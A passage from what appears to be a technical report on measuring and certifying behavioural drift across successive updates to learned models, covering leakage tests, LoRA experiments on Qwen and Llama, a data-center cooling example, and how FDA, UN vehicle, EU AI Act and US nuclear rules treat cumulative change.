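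An *anytime-valid* test keeps its error rate however often engineers check it. It works like a bet against the claim that leakage equals some value p. The engineer starts with a stake of 1 and bets at odds that are fair if the claim is true. In that case, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. The engineer can therefore reject p as soon as the stake reaches 20, without having chosen that moment in advance. After t cases with S changes, the stake is:

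stake(p) = B(1 + S, 1 + t − S) / [p^S · (1 − p)^(t − S)]

B is the beta function, which appears because the bet is spread evenly over all possible leakage rates. The upper limit on leakage is the largest p whose stake is still below 20. If there are no changes, the stake against p = 2% first reaches 20 after 451 cases.

A one-sided test needs only 172 cases because it uses bets against a single limit fixed beforehand, with half the stake on zero leakage. It can certify only that limit, while the first test gives an upper limit whatever the leakage is. In the simulations with leakage of exactly 2%, the first test falsely certified 0.05% of updates and the one-sided test falsely certified 3.3%.

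Updates that leak a little need many more cases to certify. At a true leakage of 1%, the median was 2,340 cases for the first test and 1,070 for the one-sided test. At 1.5%, the medians were about 10,000 and 5,000.

Testing several candidates on the same data also raises the chance of approving a bad one. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a developer with 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the rules allowed. Releasing any candidate that passed a test at the 5% level let a bad one through in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% level by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

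### The limit on total drift

The leakages of successive updates add up to a limit on drift from the first version. If ℓ1 is the share of all inputs that the first update changes outside its own region, ℓ2 the same share for the second update, and so on, then:

share of inputs outside every declared region on which v0 and vT differ ≤ ℓ1 + ℓ2 + … + ℓT

If an input is outside every declared region, any change to its decision during the series of updates was leakage. The limit then follows from the triangle inequality, as it does for the action disagreement rate.

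With a limit of 2% per update, the cumulative limit is 20% after ten updates and 60% after thirty. After fifty it reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out. With a limit of 5% per update, it reaches 100% after twenty.

The limit also doesn't cover changes inside the declared regions. If ten updates each declare a different tenth of the inputs, the limit no longer covers any inputs. If thirty updates to the cooling controller all declare heat waves, each one can make it run warmer in heat waves without any leakage. The operator would still need to compare v30 with v0 inside the declared regions.

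For the limit to hold with 95% confidence over an endless series of updates, the tests must share one error budget. Usama and Qadir, like Balachandran, give each update a share inversely proportional to the square of its number in the series. This requires fairly few extra cases. With no observed changes, certifying a 2% limit takes about 480 cases for the first update and 840 for the thirtieth.

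Certification requires a stricter error level if operators reuse one set of audit cases to decide which versions to release. If v1 was released because it did well on those cases, they are no longer an independent test of the step from v1 to v2. Engineers can avoid this problem by using fresh cases at every update. Otherwise, they have to allow for every release history that could have occurred. With four candidates per update, plus the option of keeping the current version, each update has five possible outcomes, so there are 5^t possible histories by update t. The engineers then have to divide the error level for update t by 5^t.

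By the thirtieth update, certifying a candidate with no observed changes would require about 3,300 reused cases, compared with about 920 fresh ones. An audit set that never influences training or release decisions can be used for the whole series without the correction for reuse.

### What the updates changed

Usama and Qadir measured leakage on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most updates used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. The medical and legal updates each used 2,000 training questions from their own field. A "policy" update trained the models to classify science and technology news as business.

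To measure the noise floor, the researchers ran each unchanged model again with its questions grouped into different batches, which slightly changes the rounding in its calculations. The regrouping changed 0.71% of decisions for Qwen and 0.95% for Llama. A certificate for much less than 1% leakage is therefore not possible on ordinary hardware and software.

Every LoRA update leaked far more than that. The Qwen medical update changed 9.9% of decisions outside medicine, although accuracy on those decisions rose by 1.1 points. Of every 1,000 nonmedical questions, about 44 went from wrong to right, 33 from right to wrong, and 22 from one wrong answer to another. A reviewer who looked only at accuracy would have seen only a small improvement. Accuracy also understated the changes in ten public models that other developers had adapted from Qwen and Llama. These models differed from the originals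 on 6% to 14% of decisions, but their accuracy moved by at most 1.7 points.

Of the three updates, the policy update leaked the most, 21.8% on Qwen. The cause was an unintended pattern in the training questions, where "science and technology" was always option D and "business" was always option C. Part of what the model learned was a preference for the letter C, which it carried into questions on other subjects. Shuffling the options during training reduced leakage to 7.9%.

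The medical and legal updates mostly changed decisions that had been close. Out-of-scope decisions changed in 50% to 60% of near-ties, but in less than 0.5% of cases where the old model's top answer led by a wide margin. Schaul and colleagues saw a similar pattern in game-playing agents, where a training method that widened the gap between the best and second-best actions substantially reduced policy churn.

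The declared subject did not reliably indicate where behavior would change. Neither a language model's judgment of whether a question was in scope nor the question's similarity to the training data predicted the out-of-scope changes much better than chance. A short pilot run of the training predicted them well in seven of eight cases. But a developer who also declared the inputs the pilot flagged would have had to declare 19% to 40% of all traffic to keep leakage at 5%.

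The KL divergence between the old and new versions on out-of-scope questions tracked leakage much better, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across 256 trained variants. Pinsker's inequality helps explain this. If the old version's top two answers differ in probability by g, the new version can reverse their order only if the KL divergence on that question is at least g²/2. That minimum is 0.045 for probabilities of 60% and 30%, but only 0.0002 for 46% and 44%. For variants with leakage below 6%, the range in which an update passes or fails, the correlation between average KL and leakage fell to 0.74.

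### Keeping an update inside its region

Several common ways of making an update gentler did not work well. Applying only a quarter of the policy update reduced leakage to 4.4% on Qwen and 7.5% on Llama, but cut the intended change roughly in half. Penalizing KL divergence on the training questions, as reinforcement learning usually does, restrains the model on the questions the update is meant to change but does not constrain it on others. With a strong penalty, one Qwen run had only 2.1% leakage but lost half of the intended change, while another kept the change but had 6.8% leakage.

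*Anchoring* instead adds ordinary questions without answers to the training and penalizes KL divergence from the old version on those questions. In the main experiments, they came from outside the declared region, but including questions from inside it made little difference. The table shows the effect on leakage at the middle setting.

| Update | Qwen, plain | Qwen, anchored | Llama, plain | Llama, anchored |
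|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Policy | 21.8% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

No plain LoRA update could be certified, even at 5%. With the anchoring strength chosen for each update, all six anchored updates passed at 5% after 200 to 1,750 unlabeled cases. Only the Qwen policy update also passed at 2%. The results held on questions set aside until the end.

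On the full set of 6,277 medical questions, anchored training raised Qwen's accuracy by only 1.5 to 2.2 points, compared with 2.8 for plain training. Anchoring also worked poorly on a third model, Mistral-7B, which failed at 5% in most tests. The anchor questions had to match the format of the real traffic, and general chat text barely helped.

Average leakage can also be low when an update causes a large change in one group of inputs. In another experiment, the researchers taught Qwen 400 false facts about particular subjects. With anchoring, overall leakage was 5.3%, but the update changed 89% of answers to similar questions about other subjects. Those questions made up only 3.6% of the audit. Usama and Qadir recommend certifying each important group of inputs separately and dividing the error budget among the groups.

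The researchers also applied four updates in sequence: a medical update, a legal update, a policy update and a set of edited facts. They then compared the final model with the original outside all four regions.

| After four updates | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Drift with plain training | 19.0% | 41.1% |
| Drift with anchoring | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Certified limit from adding the four leakages | 12.0% | 17.6% |
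| Certified limit from comparing directly with the original | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Adding the steps gave a valid limit on total drift, but the limit was about three times the actual drift. Comparing directly with the original model gave a much closer result and required only that the original could still run. The training anchored each update to the version just before it, so nothing pulled the later models back toward the original. Four updates are too few to show whether drift would stay low over thirty, and the researchers did not repeat the sequence on the questions they had set aside.

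### Changed decisions and worse decisions

Researchers measured disagreement between versions well before these certificates existed. In 2016, Milani Fard and colleagues studied *prediction churn*, the differences between the predictions of successive models, and reduced it by training each new model partly to imitate the previous one. In 2021, Yan and colleagues focused on *negative flips*, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, negative flips can make up from 0% to 9% of cases, which is why users may find an improved model less dependable. Both groups aimed to train models that change less, but they counted changes over all inputs and gave no guarantee about a particular update.

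DISCERN, Balachandran's test for lost accuracy, needs labels only for cases where the old and new versions disagree, so it saves the most labels when disagreements are rare. At a disagreement rate of 10%, it needs roughly a tenth of the labels required by a reviewer who ignores disagreements, and Balachandran proved that no valid method can improve on this by more than about a constant factor. Reviewers may let an AI judge choose which disagreements to label, and a bad judge wastes labels without invalidating the result. But the guarantee fails if the choice depends on the correct answer, as when a company labels cases because customers complained about them.

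DISCERN's tests support the objection that divergence doesn't necessarily mean harm. One type of update, which halved the rank of a classifier's final weight matrix to reduce the compute needed to run it, changed a median of 15% of decisions and lowered accuracy by 14 points. The Qwen medical update changed about 12% of all decisions and raised accuracy. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the amount of disagreement whether an update raised or lowered accuracy.

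DISCERN would probably approve the medical update, even though it changed a tenth of the nonmedical answers. A leakage limit would reject the update and lose the 44 corrected answers per 1,000. The better argument for the limit is that developers will mostly test a medical update on medicine. Changes elsewhere may be good on balance, but nobody has examined them. An operator could use both methods, measuring leakage to find unexpected changes and then labeling those changes to decide whether to keep them.

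The slice-by-slice method of Zhang and colleagues tests for harm within groups of cases, such as languages or types of customer. In one simulation, a candidate was acceptable in 31 groups and slightly below the allowed margin in one. A rule that blocks release only when harm is statistically significant released the candidate in 99.7% of trials, while a rule that requires evidence of non-inferiority in every group released it in 2.6%.

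Adding groups made the first rule worse, because its correction for multiple tests required stronger evidence of harm. The stricter rule needs no such correction, since the one bad group has to pass its own test at the 5% level. But it needs a lot of data, and in experiments with real images of digits it kept the old version every time.

### Applying the test to a controller

All three methods come from 2026 preprints on language models and classifiers, which answer one case at a time. The leakage test assumes independent cases, but a cooling controller's readings from five minutes apart are almost the same case. A log of 451 consecutive readings covers less than 38 hours, perhaps all in mild weather, and would not show how the controller behaves in July. If engineers counted each day as one case, collecting 451 cases would take 15 months.

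Seasons also break the assumption that the rate being measured stays fixed. When Balachandran changed the mix of cases during a test, DISCERN's 95% intervals missed the running average in 6.4% of runs with gradual change and 15.9% with sudden bursts. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases mostly fixed this, but at a plant where each day is one case, 2,000 cases would take more than five years.

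Robotics researchers avoid the problem of dependent readings by treating a whole trial as one case. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) compares two robot policies by running each repeatedly, and lets the evaluator stop early without inflating the error rate. Its method needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. *AnyRank* (2026) extends this kind of testing to ranking several policies, and warns that trials on real robots are often too few for the usual large-sample formulas. These methods measure how well a policy performs, so engineers would have to adapt them to measure how much it has changed.

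They could not count a trial as changed if any decision in it changed, because at 288 decisions a day and a 1% chance of change in each, about 94% of days would contain at least one change. They would need a coarser outcome, such as whether the chillers started in a different order or the hall's peak temperature moved into a different band.

The controller's influence on its own inputs is harder to handle. Suppose an update declares a change for afternoons above 30 °C and lets the hall run warmer during them. In the evening, outside the declared region, the old and new versions would choose the same action for any given reading, so shadow mode would show zero leakage. But the hall is still warm from the afternoon, so evening temperatures and chiller use differ from what they would have been under the old version. The certificate would correctly describe the change in policy but give a misleading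 picture of how the plant behaves in the evening.

The new version may also visit some situations more often. Usama and Qadir show how far a certificate carries over to a different mix of inputs. If no situation outside the region becomes more than five times as common, a limit of 2% of all inputs rises to 10%. If the new version creates situations that never occurred under the old one, there is no limit.

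Language models show a similar effect when they write long answers, because each word becomes part of the input for the next. Rerunning the same model in different batches changed less than 1% of multiple-choice decisions but 4% to 7% of final answers to math problems. In open-ended chat, it changed the substance of 11% to 21% of responses, and no update could be certified even at 10%. A controller that runs for months resembles open-ended chat more than a multiple-choice test, although feedback in a stable plant corrects some small differences.

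The limit on total drift can also fail when actions are continuous. An engineer might count a setpoint as changed only if it moves by more than 0.5 °C. Each of the thirty 0.1 °C steps in the directed cooling series would then have zero leakage, and the sum would be zero, although v30 runs 3.0 °C warmer than v0. The proof requires that a decision left unchanged by each of two successive updates is also the same after both, which isn't always true when small changes are ignored.

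Sorting setpoints into fixed one-degree bands would restore the rule. But if setpoints are spread evenly within the bands, an update that shifts them all by 0.1 °C moves 10% of them into the next band, so every such update would fail a 5% test. Engineers can instead measure the average absolute difference in degrees, because the difference between the first and last versions is then at most the sum of the differences from each update.

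The operator could run a closed-loop version of the test in a simulator, defining the declared region by things the controller cannot influence, such as outdoor temperature, server load or a failed chiller. Engineers would draw simulated weeks at random from outside the region, including weeks that follow a heat wave, and start each from the conditions the version under test would have created. They would run the old and new versions separately through the same weather and loads, and count a week as changed if the chosen outcome differs. With the one-sided test, 172 weeks without a change would certify a 2% limit for the simulated plant. Running v0 through the same weeks would measure the total drift directly, so the operator would not have to add up thirty limits.

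## What medical, driving and EU rules ask for when a learned system changes

The operator could measure the total change by running v0 and v30 through the same simulated weeks. The rules the company works under determine whether anyone outside it sees the result. Regulators of medical devices, automated vehicles and high-risk AI all accept that learned systems will change after approval, and none wants to review every update. Their rules differ on which changes still need approval, which version serves as the comparison, whether developers must add up small changes, and what the regulator receives.

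### Medical devices before change plans

FDA reviews most moderate- and high-risk medical devices before they go on sale. Under the *510(k)* route, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market. The riskiest devices need *premarket approval*, for which the manufacturer must provide direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. On both routes, the manufacturer generally has to return to FDA before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

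FDA's 2017 guidance on when changed software needs a new 510(k) advises manufacturers to compare each changed device with the version FDA most recently cleared, not with the latest release, and to consider the combined effect of all changes since then. But manufacturers make this comparison themselves, and if they decide the combined effect is not significant, the analysis stays in their own files.

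This approach suits software that changes occasionally. FDA's 2019 discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* addressed software that changes all the time. Most AI programs FDA had cleared by then were "locked", meaning they always gave the same result for the same input. An *adaptive* program changes its behavior as it learns, so it may respond to an input differently from the version FDA reviewed. FDA expected many changes to involve retraining on new data, and under the 2017 guidance each retraining could require a new review.

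Under the paper's proposal, manufacturers would describe future changes in advance, submitting a range of permitted changes to the original device's specifications and a protocol for making them safely. Congress gave the idea a legal basis in December 2022 through section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and final guidance in December 2024, according to Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a consulting firm's transcript of the final version. National Law Review dates the edition now in force to August 18, 2025.

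### What goes into a change plan

Under section 515C, a manufacturer can make a change without a new submission if the change is consistent with a *predetermined change control plan* that FDA authorized along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends what to put in the plan. It covers software that updates itself automatically as well as software that engineers retrain and release. Unlike section 515C, the guidance is not binding.

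A plan has three parts. The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer plans and the performance it expects from them. The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, including the acceptance criteria each change must meet. In the *impact assessment*, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

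In the impact assessment, FDA also asks manufacturers to compare the device with each modification against the unmodified device, to explain how one modification affects another, and to describe the combined effect of making them all. The unmodified device is a fixed reference, but the manufacturer writes the assessment before training any of the later versions. The assessment is therefore a forecast of the baseline divergence, which the manufacturer still has to measure.

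The acceptance criteria determine which comparison the manufacturer makes at each update. Suppose an insulin-dosing controller keeps patients' blood glucose in the target range 72% of the time, and its plan allows an update if the new version's percentage is at most one point lower than the previous version's. Ten updates that each lose 0.9 points would all meet this criterion, but patients would end up in range only 63% of the time. If the criterion compared each update with the original version, the second would fail because the total loss would be 1.8 points.

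The first criterion has the same weakness as the Reset rule in the simulations by Feng and colleagues. A reviewer who carefully read the part of the assessment on combined effects could ask for a limit on the total loss before authorizing the plan. Manufacturers could also add a declared region and a leakage limit to the protocol, as Usama and Qadir proposed for language models, to show that retraining changed only what the plan covers.

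### What FDA receives afterward

A manufacturer that follows its plan doesn't send FDA a submission for each update. FDA tells the manufacturer to record the change and the supporting analysis in its quality system, the procedures and records that device manufacturers have to maintain. FDA inspectors can examine these records. Section 515C also lets FDA require manufacturers to notify the agency if a device does not function as intended under its plan.

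If a manufacturer releases an update even though retraining failed or the new version missed its performance criteria, the update deviates from the plan and probably needs a new submission. FDA generally treats a device with such a deviation as adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell and allows FDA to seek its seizure. If each version performs slightly worse than the last but still meets the criteria, the updates do not deviate from the plan, however large the total loss.

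Users may learn more about a change than FDA does. FDA recommends that manufacturers update the labeling to describe each change and summarize current performance, and that they tell users about changes, for example through a version history. In the insulin example, someone who had kept the first label could compare its 72% with the 63% on the latest one. The public summary of FDA's decision should also list the planned changes and the performance requirements, but it describes the plan at the time of authorization and doesn't cover what the manufacturer later did under it.

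Section 515C requires a comparison with a fixed version in one situation. If a manufacturer submits a new device under the 510(k) route and its predicate has a change plan, FDA must compare the new device with the version of the predicate "cleared or approved prior to changes made under the PCCP". A manufacturer that put the tenth retrained controller into a new pump and used the old pump as the predicate would have to compare the tenth controller with the original, and FDA would see the full nine-point loss.

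Without this provision, updates made under a plan could lower the standard for new devices before FDA had reviewed the result. But the reference can still change, because a device that includes the updates can serve as a predicate once FDA clears it. The next new pump could then be compared with a controller that achieves 63%. FDA would see each loss, but each comparison would cover only the change since the last clearance.

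### The UN regulation on automated driving

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a government authority approves each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Under a 1958 agreement, countries recognize one another's approvals for vehicles that meet UN regulations. On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first such regulation for fully automated driving, provisionally numbered 185.

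The regulation is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected start date within about a month of the June vote, but the formal notification from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from July 30, 2026 to object, so the regulation can't take effect before about the end of January 2027. It fails if more than a fifth of them object.

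To be approved, a driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Because this standard stays the same from one update to the next, a system that starts out much safer than a careful human could lose most of that advantage over thirty updates and still meet it.

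To show that they meet the standard, manufacturers need a *safety management system*, a set of company procedures that auditors check and that covers the driving system from design to retirement. They must also write a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the simulators have to meet credibility criteria. After approval, manufacturers must monitor and report on the cars' performance in service. Each car must also have a recorder that stores safety-relevant data.

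GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from a website that tracks vehicle regulations, reports that the Japanese co-chair of the working group said the regulation relies more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. This gives manufacturers more freedom to test new kinds of systems properly, but it makes successive versions harder to compare. An authority could compare the scores of v0 and v30 if every version had to run the same tests, but two safety cases may both be convincing while relying on different tests.

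In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking type approval, so Waymo needed no federal approval before deploying its August 2025 release. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a parallel global technical regulation that has similar requirements and suits countries that use self-certification. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and plans to accept comments until July 31, 2027. The updated guidance may include a chapter on continuous safety monitoring and improvements after deployment.

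### Software updates under UN Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156 sets rules for vehicle software updates in general. Its definition of software includes digital data as well as instructions, according to Glama's *UN R156*, an unofficial copy of the regulation. A neural network's weights are digital data, so a retrained network counts as a software update.

The regulation requires manufacturers to have a *software update management system*. An authority audits this system and certifies it for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must work out which approved systems the update affects and whether it changes any parameters or functions the approval depends on. If it does, the manufacturer must notify the authority, which can extend the approval or ask for more tests. If it doesn't, the manufacturer documents its reasoning and can release the update.

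Part of this assessment uses the vehicle as approved as a fixed reference. The manufacturer has to consider whether an update adds or alters functions that were absent or inactive when the authority approved the vehicle. Adding motorway driving would clearly count, but a gradual change in following distance might not, because the function is the same and the approval may not specify a distance.

The vehicle's software identification number could also give a false impression of stability. Regulation 156 uses this number to identify the software relevant to an approval, and it has to change only if an update leads to an extended or new approval. If none of thirty updates does, v30 can carry the same number as v0. The manufacturer also keeps a register of every software version, with data for verifying the files. An authority can inspect the register and see that the software has changed thirty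 times, but not how much the car's driving has changed.

### The unsettled threshold for updates

Regulators have not agreed how large an update to an automated driving system must be before it needs more than the manufacturer's own review. GlobalAutoRegs summaries of the working papers list "system updates and thresholds" among the subjects for a second phase of work. A separate item on adapting software parameters could also matter for retrained systems. The group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

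A guidance document on interpreting the regulation should arrive sooner, with adoption planned for March 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* summarizes a May 2026 version. The summary covers safety management, safety cases and monitoring after deployment, but doesn't mention a threshold for updates.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers have an AI management system covering data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. Authorities would audit this system and would not need to approve each updated model again, a task they probably couldn't keep up with. But unless the company's procedures include a comparison with the approved version, an auditor who finds that the company followed them at every update still won't know how much the car's behavior has changed in total after thirty updates.

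Japan has raised concerns about *end-to-end* systems, in which one AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. Its paper lists limited insight into the model's decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty in finding the causes of accidents. These systems would also make Regulation 156's assessment harder. Any retraining could affect every driving function, so the manufacturer couldn't limit its review to one module, as it might after retraining a separate pedestrian detector. Waymo's recall suggests that such a limit isn't safe even with separate modules, because a new prediction method changed how an older feature behaved.

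Approving a driving system separately from the car could make cumulative change harder to follow. The United Kingdom notes in a paper on this option that a supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility could be unclear. If several car companies install a system that its supplier retrains, each company may know only the versions it received, and only the supplier may still be able to run v0.

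In-service monitoring could give an authority a better view of cumulative change. The European Commission has presented work on *safety performance indicators*, which count early warnings, such as near misses, as well as crashes. Researchers tested some indicators on recorded human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, scoring 0.883, which means it would indicate a higher risk for a randomly chosen crash than for a randomly chosen normal drive about 88% of the time.

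An indicator like this would reveal drift if manufacturers reported it for every version since approval. They would also have to report v0's result in simulated current traffic, to show how much of any change came from the software.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. The *provider* of such a system, usually its developer, must carry out or obtain a *conformity assessment* before the system goes on the market or into use. This assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. A *substantial modification* to the system requires a new assessment.

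Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Even a large change therefore leaves the original assessment in place if the provider planned for it, or if the system still meets every requirement and keeps its purpose.

Article 43(4) makes a more specific exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will remain compliant as it changes. These requirements resemble those for FDA's change plan, although the Act does not explicitly require an account of the planned changes' combined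 effect.

The exemption may not cover every learning controller. Recital 128, which explains the provision, describes systems that adapt automatically. An operator who retrains a controller each month, tests it and releases a new version might not have a system that "continues to learn" in this sense. Changes the provider planned for in the initial assessment would probably still be exempt, because the definition of substantial modification also excludes them.

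The Act doesn't specify whether several small unplanned changes can together become a substantial modification. Its reference to the *initial* assessment suggests that they can, since thirty updates may take a system well outside what that assessment covered even if no single update does. The Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on applying the concept, and these could settle the question.

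The provider also has to keep the system compliant throughout its life and monitor its performance, which protects against harm better than against drift. If v30 no longer meets the accuracy requirement, the provider has to act, whether or not any update counted as substantial.

The question of small changes also arises when the operator is not the developer. Suppose a data center buys a high-risk controller and retrains it on its own logs. Under Article 25, an operator that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties. If each retraining is too small to count as substantial, the data center might never take on those duties, while the vendor's assessment still describes the controller as it was when sold.

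### Safety components and the new dates

Annex III of the Act classifies AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Data centers can be part of critical digital infrastructure, but a cooling controller in one is not automatically a safety component. Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that protect the infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. It gives fire-alarm control in cloud computing centers as an example.

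Under this description, a controller that sets the everyday air temperature may fall outside the high-risk category, because the data center can't operate without cooling. A separate learned system that starts emergency cooling when a chiller fails is more likely to fall within it. For detecting drift, the everyday controller seems more important to cover, since it determines how much time the emergency system has to act.

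For critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. It registers the system with a national authority and keeps the technical documentation, including a description of relevant changes over the system's life, for ten years. The authority can demand the documentation but does not receive it routinely. Providers must report serious incidents, within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but these reports come only after any drift that contributed to the incident has caused harm.

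The Act mostly leaves cars to vehicle-approval law, so an automated driving system in Europe would fall mainly under rules like Regulation 185.

These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2, 2026. A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026 and moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). High-risk AI in products that already need approval under other EU laws has until August 2, 2028.

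High-risk systems already in use when the duties begin generally stay exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A controller that went into service in 2026 could therefore stay exempt after any number of small retrainings, unless regulators or courts count their combined effect as a significant change.

### Analysis: thirty cooling updates under each regime

Neither FDA rules nor the UN vehicle regulations cover cooling plants, but applying their logic to the directed cooling series (thirty upward steps of 0.1 °C) shows where the total change of 3.0 °C would be detected. The table compares a limit of 0.2 °C on each step with a limit of 1.0 °C on the total change since approval. The EU column assumes that the controller is a safety component and that its planned changes are those within the limit.

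| | FDA change plan | UN approval | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each step | No submission for any update | No notification for any update | No new assessment for any update |
| Limit on the total | New submission before update 11 | Notification before update 11 | New assessment at update 11, if the change also affects compliance |
| Who reviews update 11 | FDA | The approval authority | The company itself |
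| Other ways for the total to come out | Inspection, or a later 510(k) | Audit of the update register, or in-service reports | A request from the authority, or an incident |

When the limit applies to each step, no single update requires the company to show the 3.0 °C to anyone outside it. FDA's reviewers would have the best chance of preventing this, because they see the plan before the first update. The impact assessment would have to describe the combined effect of thirty updates at the full 0.2 °C, which is 6.0 °C. A reviewer should notice if the plan set no limit on the number of updates, because the combined effect would then be unlimited too.

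A poorly written plan could be worse than none. Without a plan, the operator would follow the 2017 guidance and compare every update with v0. If its engineers considered anything above 1.0 °C significant, the eleventh update would need a new submission. A plan with only a step limit removes the need for that comparison. FDA would then see the total change from v0 only if an inspector looked for it or the operator submitted a new device, and years might pass before either happened.

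Under the UN approach, the outcome depends on whether the approval documents mention the setpoint. If they specify only a maximum of 27 °C, v0's mean of 22.0 °C and v30's mean of 25.0 °C are both acceptable. An auditor who opened the update register would find thirty entries, each explaining why the update didn't affect the approval. To find the total change in setpoint, the auditor would have to ask for each version's mean or have the company run v0 and v30 under the same conditions.

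In-service reports could show the cumulative change earlier, depending on the baseline they use. With ten updates a year, annual reports that compare each year with the previous one would show a rise of 1.0 °C three years in a row, while reports that compare each year with v0 would show rises of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 °C.

The EU rules give outsiders the fewest chances to see the total change. Even if the eleventh update were a substantial modification, the company itself would reassess the controller and update the documents. If the controller weren't a safety component, the company wouldn't have to do even that. An investigator looking into why the servers overheated so soon after a chiller failed might be the first outsider to learn of the 3.0 °C change.

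All three regimes already require or recommend a document that could include the total divergence from the baseline: the labeling for a medical device, the in-service report for a car, and the EU's description of changes over the system's life. Reporting it would take one more line, provided the company had kept v0 in working order. US nuclear plants already have to send their regulator regular summaries of the changes they make without prior approval.

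## How nuclear regulation counts cumulative change

US nuclear plants run for decades under one license, while their operators replace pumps, revise procedures and redo safety calculations. Under the regulation 10 CFR 50.59, operators can make many of these changes without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and they compare each one with the plant as it stands now. For changes that need approval, the NRC describes in Regulatory Guide 1.174 how operators can estimate the added risk, and it asks them to track the total.

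### Changes without prior approval

To get a license, an operator submits a *final safety analysis report*, which describes the plant and shows how it would withstand various accidents. The operator must then keep the report up to date. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the current text of section 50.59, requires a license amendment for any change that alters the technical specifications in the license or meets any of eight criteria.

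Four of the criteria apply if a change causes "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of an equipment malfunction, or the consequences of either. The other four apply if the change:

- makes a new type of accident possible
- makes a malfunction with a new result possible
- exceeds or alters a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel
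- departs from the calculation methods in the report.

The criteria determine whether the NRC has to review a change before it is made, not whether the change is safe, which is why NRC (1997) called the section a "regulatory threshold."

The 1960s version of the rule required approval if a probability or consequence "may be increased" at all. In 1995, Millstone Unit 1 was found to have refueled in a way that its safety analysis did not cover, which raised questions about how plants were using the rule. NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) concluded that a strict reading of the old wording was burdensome and had no clear safety benefit, so the agency began to allow minimal increases without approval.

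Operators compare each change with the report "as updated", not with the original. The updated report includes changes made since the operator last filed an update, so the baseline moves after every change. The Reset rule that Feng and colleagues simulated uses the same comparison.

In one of NRC's examples, a report lists backup pumps as delivering 700 gallons of water per minute, but tests show they now deliver only 500. If the operator's analysis shows that 500 is enough to stay within the barriers' design limits, the operator can keep the pumps and change the report to 500 without approval. It would then compare the next change with 500.

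### How much a minimal increase allows

The NRC defined a minimal increase in radiation dose as at most 10% of the gap between the dose currently calculated for an accident and the regulatory limit. For some accidents, a lower guideline value also applies.

In another of the agency's examples, the calculated dose to control-room staff after an accident is 4 rem and the limit is 5 rem. A change can raise the dose without approval by at most 10% of the remaining gap, which here is 0.1 rem, so a single change that raised the dose to 4.5 rem would need approval. Seven successive changes that each used the full 10% could raise it to about 4.52 rem without approval. The dose could never pass 5 rem this way, because the permitted increase shrinks as the dose approaches the limit.

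A moving baseline also preserves improvements. If an operator lowers a calculated dose, later increases are measured from the lower value. Some operators objected that an earlier safety improvement could therefore make a later change require approval.

For accident frequencies and malfunctions, the test is mostly a matter of judgment. NEI 96-07, guidance from an industry group called the Nuclear Energy Institute, covered changes whose effect on a probability was too small or uncertain to establish. In the wording NRC quoted in 1999, operators did not have to count such a change as an increase if there was "no clear trend towards increasing the probability". NRC accepted this approach and said the new rule allowed somewhat more.

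The guidance applies to one change at a time, so it has the same weakness as comparing successive versions when each step is below the noise floor. Suppose engineers know an accident's frequency only to within a factor of two, and each change raises it by 5%. No single change would have a discernible effect, but after twenty the accident would be about 2.7 times as frequent.

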